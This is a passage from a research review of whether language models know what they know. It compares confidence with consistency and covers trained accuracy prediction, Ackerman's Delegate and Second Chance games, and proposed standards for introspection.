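where H is the entropy of the probabilities. The result is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. Its consistency is 0.58. If its favourite is correct, its accuracy is 0.85, and if one of the others is correct, its accuracy is 0.05, but its consistency is the same in both cases.

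The researchers trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy before answering, then tested them on topics left out of the training. They added a component that reads the prediction from the model's internal activity, rather than asking the model to state a number. On the new topics, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with almost none for the percentages the models stated before this training.

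Whether the predictions followed accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the questions, so the improvement is not clear evidence of a large gain in self-knowledge. On unfamiliar medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was highly confident about many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, although its accuracy was lower than that on many questions. On arithmetic, its predictions were more closely correlated with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

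This is probably because the arithmetic test closely resembled the training questions. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the less similar a question was to the training data, the more predictions tracked consistency rather than accuracy (r = 0.49).

The paper likens the accuracy signal to third-person knowledge. A model learns from its training results how well it does on certain kinds of question, as an outside observer could. Arithmetic makes this especially easy because longer numbers are reliably harder. The correlation of 0.99 may therefore be poor evidence of self-knowledge. The consistency signal is less accurate, but it depends on the model's own answers. It also emerged earlier in training and carried over to new subjects.

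For this reason, the researchers question whether consistency and metacognition are competing explanations. A model has no access to the truth apart from what it has learned, so it may be unable to tell a firmly held false belief from a true one. They cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they see follows their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. Steyvers and Peters describe a similar theory by the psychologist Asher Koriat, in which confidence comes from how well the candidate answers in a person's mind agree. Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts commitment better than it predicts correctness also fits this view.

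An experimenter can reasonably count consistency as limited self-knowledge, provided they say what it leaves out. Consistency can support the claim that a model can tell when its answer is unsettled, but not that it can tell when its answer is wrong. These experiments also show what a model can be trained to do, and the stated confidence of a model without that training may depend on something other than consistency.

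To test for this, the experimenter can run the answer query ten times with random sampling on and select the questions that always get the same answer. Suppose there are 300 of these, 240 answered correctly and 60 wrongly. If the average confidence is 92 for the correct answers and 91 for the wrong ones, the model's confidence doesn't reveal its consistent mistakes. If the averages are 92 and 75, something besides consistency affects the model's confidence, though that may just be the general difficulty of the questions.

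### Games that avoid self-reports

Another approach gives a model a reason to use its confidence without asking the model to state it. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed this idea from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

In the Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions as a baseline. It then sees the questions again in a new context and either answers each one or passes it to a teammate, with the goal of getting as many correct answers as possible as a team. Examples at the start show how often the teammate is right. A model that can assess its own knowledge should give the teammate the questions it got wrong in the baseline.

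Ackerman measured the relationship between baseline correctness and the decision to answer, controlling for the question's topic, length, rated difficulty and similar features. Many models showed a significant relationship, and newer models generally did better, but across 17 models and four question sets the relationship never exceeded 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Replacing correctness with the spread of the model's baseline probabilities raised the maximum to nearly 0.5. This comparison is more sensitive because it doesn't penalise a model for being confidently wrong, but for the same reason it can't distinguish knowledge of correctness from knowledge of consistency.

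Visible signs of difficulty often predicted decisions to delegate at least as well as the model's own record did. Nearly 30% of the signs that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for instance, delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Ackerman suggests that models tend to "play a part", choosing as they would expect someone to choose when given such a question. The controls also didn't include how other models did on each question, so some of the remaining relationship between a model's record and its decisions may reflect the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found.

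Good judgement about when to delegate should make the team more accurate than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. But team accuracy can be misleading because it also depends on how willing a model is to delegate, and OpenAI's models were nearly always too reluctant. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the games, eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on science questions and only two did on factual ones, but much of the difference came from delegating too often and from answers that changed between the baseline and the game.

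Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a baseline question again without its earlier answer, told that the answer was wrong, and asked to choose a different one. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would have answered. Because a new prompt can change answers by itself, in a control version the model is told only that its earlier response was "lost in transmission". If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game, the increase is 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, which gives a score of 0.375.

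The best models scored about half of the maximum. Some may have used strategies that don't require self-knowledge, such as choosing at random, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. Ackerman checked for each of these. If a model chose at random, its accuracy would fall to chance on questions it had previously got wrong. If it picked implausible options, it would avoid its second-favourite answer, and if it answered more erratically, its probabilities would be more spread out. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both question sets that none of these strategies could explain.

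The games make it harder for a model to succeed by repeating phrases about uncertainty that it learned in training. The other tests are still needed, because a decision to delegate can rest on difficulty or consistency as easily as a yes-or-no claim to know can. The decision also depends on the model's view of its teammate and its willingness to give up a question, neither of which affects a separate knowledge claim.

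### Is prediction enough?

Researchers disagree about whether a report that predicts correctness counts as metacognition. Steyvers and Peters take a functional view, in which a measurable correspondence between confidence and accuracy is evidence of metacognition. They compare token confidence with the behaviour of rats, which wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in a decision.

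Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a model shows an equally minimal form of introspection when it correctly infers its own temperature setting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that this isn't enough if the model infers the setting from text that anyone could read. It proposes that the model should infer the setting better than a different model given the same prompt and generated sentence. Pairwise calibration applies much the same standard to knowledge.

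Evidence from other kinds of self-prediction is mixed. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted their behaviour from their own measured history with an average correlation of 0.19, while another model given the same history reached 0.28. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also concludes that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would act. These studies concern behaviour, and a model could know how it tends to act without knowing which of its answers are right.

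*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter standard with two conditions. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way the input alone can't explain, and the report must come from a second-order process, one that represents something about the model's own first-order states.

Singh and colleagues show how easily a study can fail the first condition. In an earlier experiment, models had learned to predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' own internal activity, which seemed to require access to that activity. But when Singh's team trained simple classifiers on the input alone, the classifiers did as well as the models. When the team used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would reach by always choosing the most common label.

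The second condition is harder to test. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal quantity exceeds a threshold. The rule could be highly accurate without representing anything about its own state. A knowledge claim could work the same way. If a question about David Soul strongly activates "Chicago", that activation might directly make "Yes" more likely, with no separate process that evaluates whether the model knows the answer. The d′ or AUROC would be the same with or without such a process.

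For the three queries, the most useful standard lies between these views: a model's reports should describe its own answers better than they describe the answers of equally accurate models. An experimenter can settle with data whether a model meets this standard. Predicting correctness is not enough, because a model can do that by judging how difficult a question is, and replies alone cannot show that a model has a second-order process.

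To show that a good score reflects self-knowledge, researchers will need evidence from inside the model. Singh and colleagues point to a similar dispute over animals, where critics explained apparent signs of uncertainty monitoring as first-order responses, and researchers made progress by combining behavioural and neural evidence. The equivalent in a language model would be to find a process that affects the knowledge claim and can be disrupted without changing the answer.
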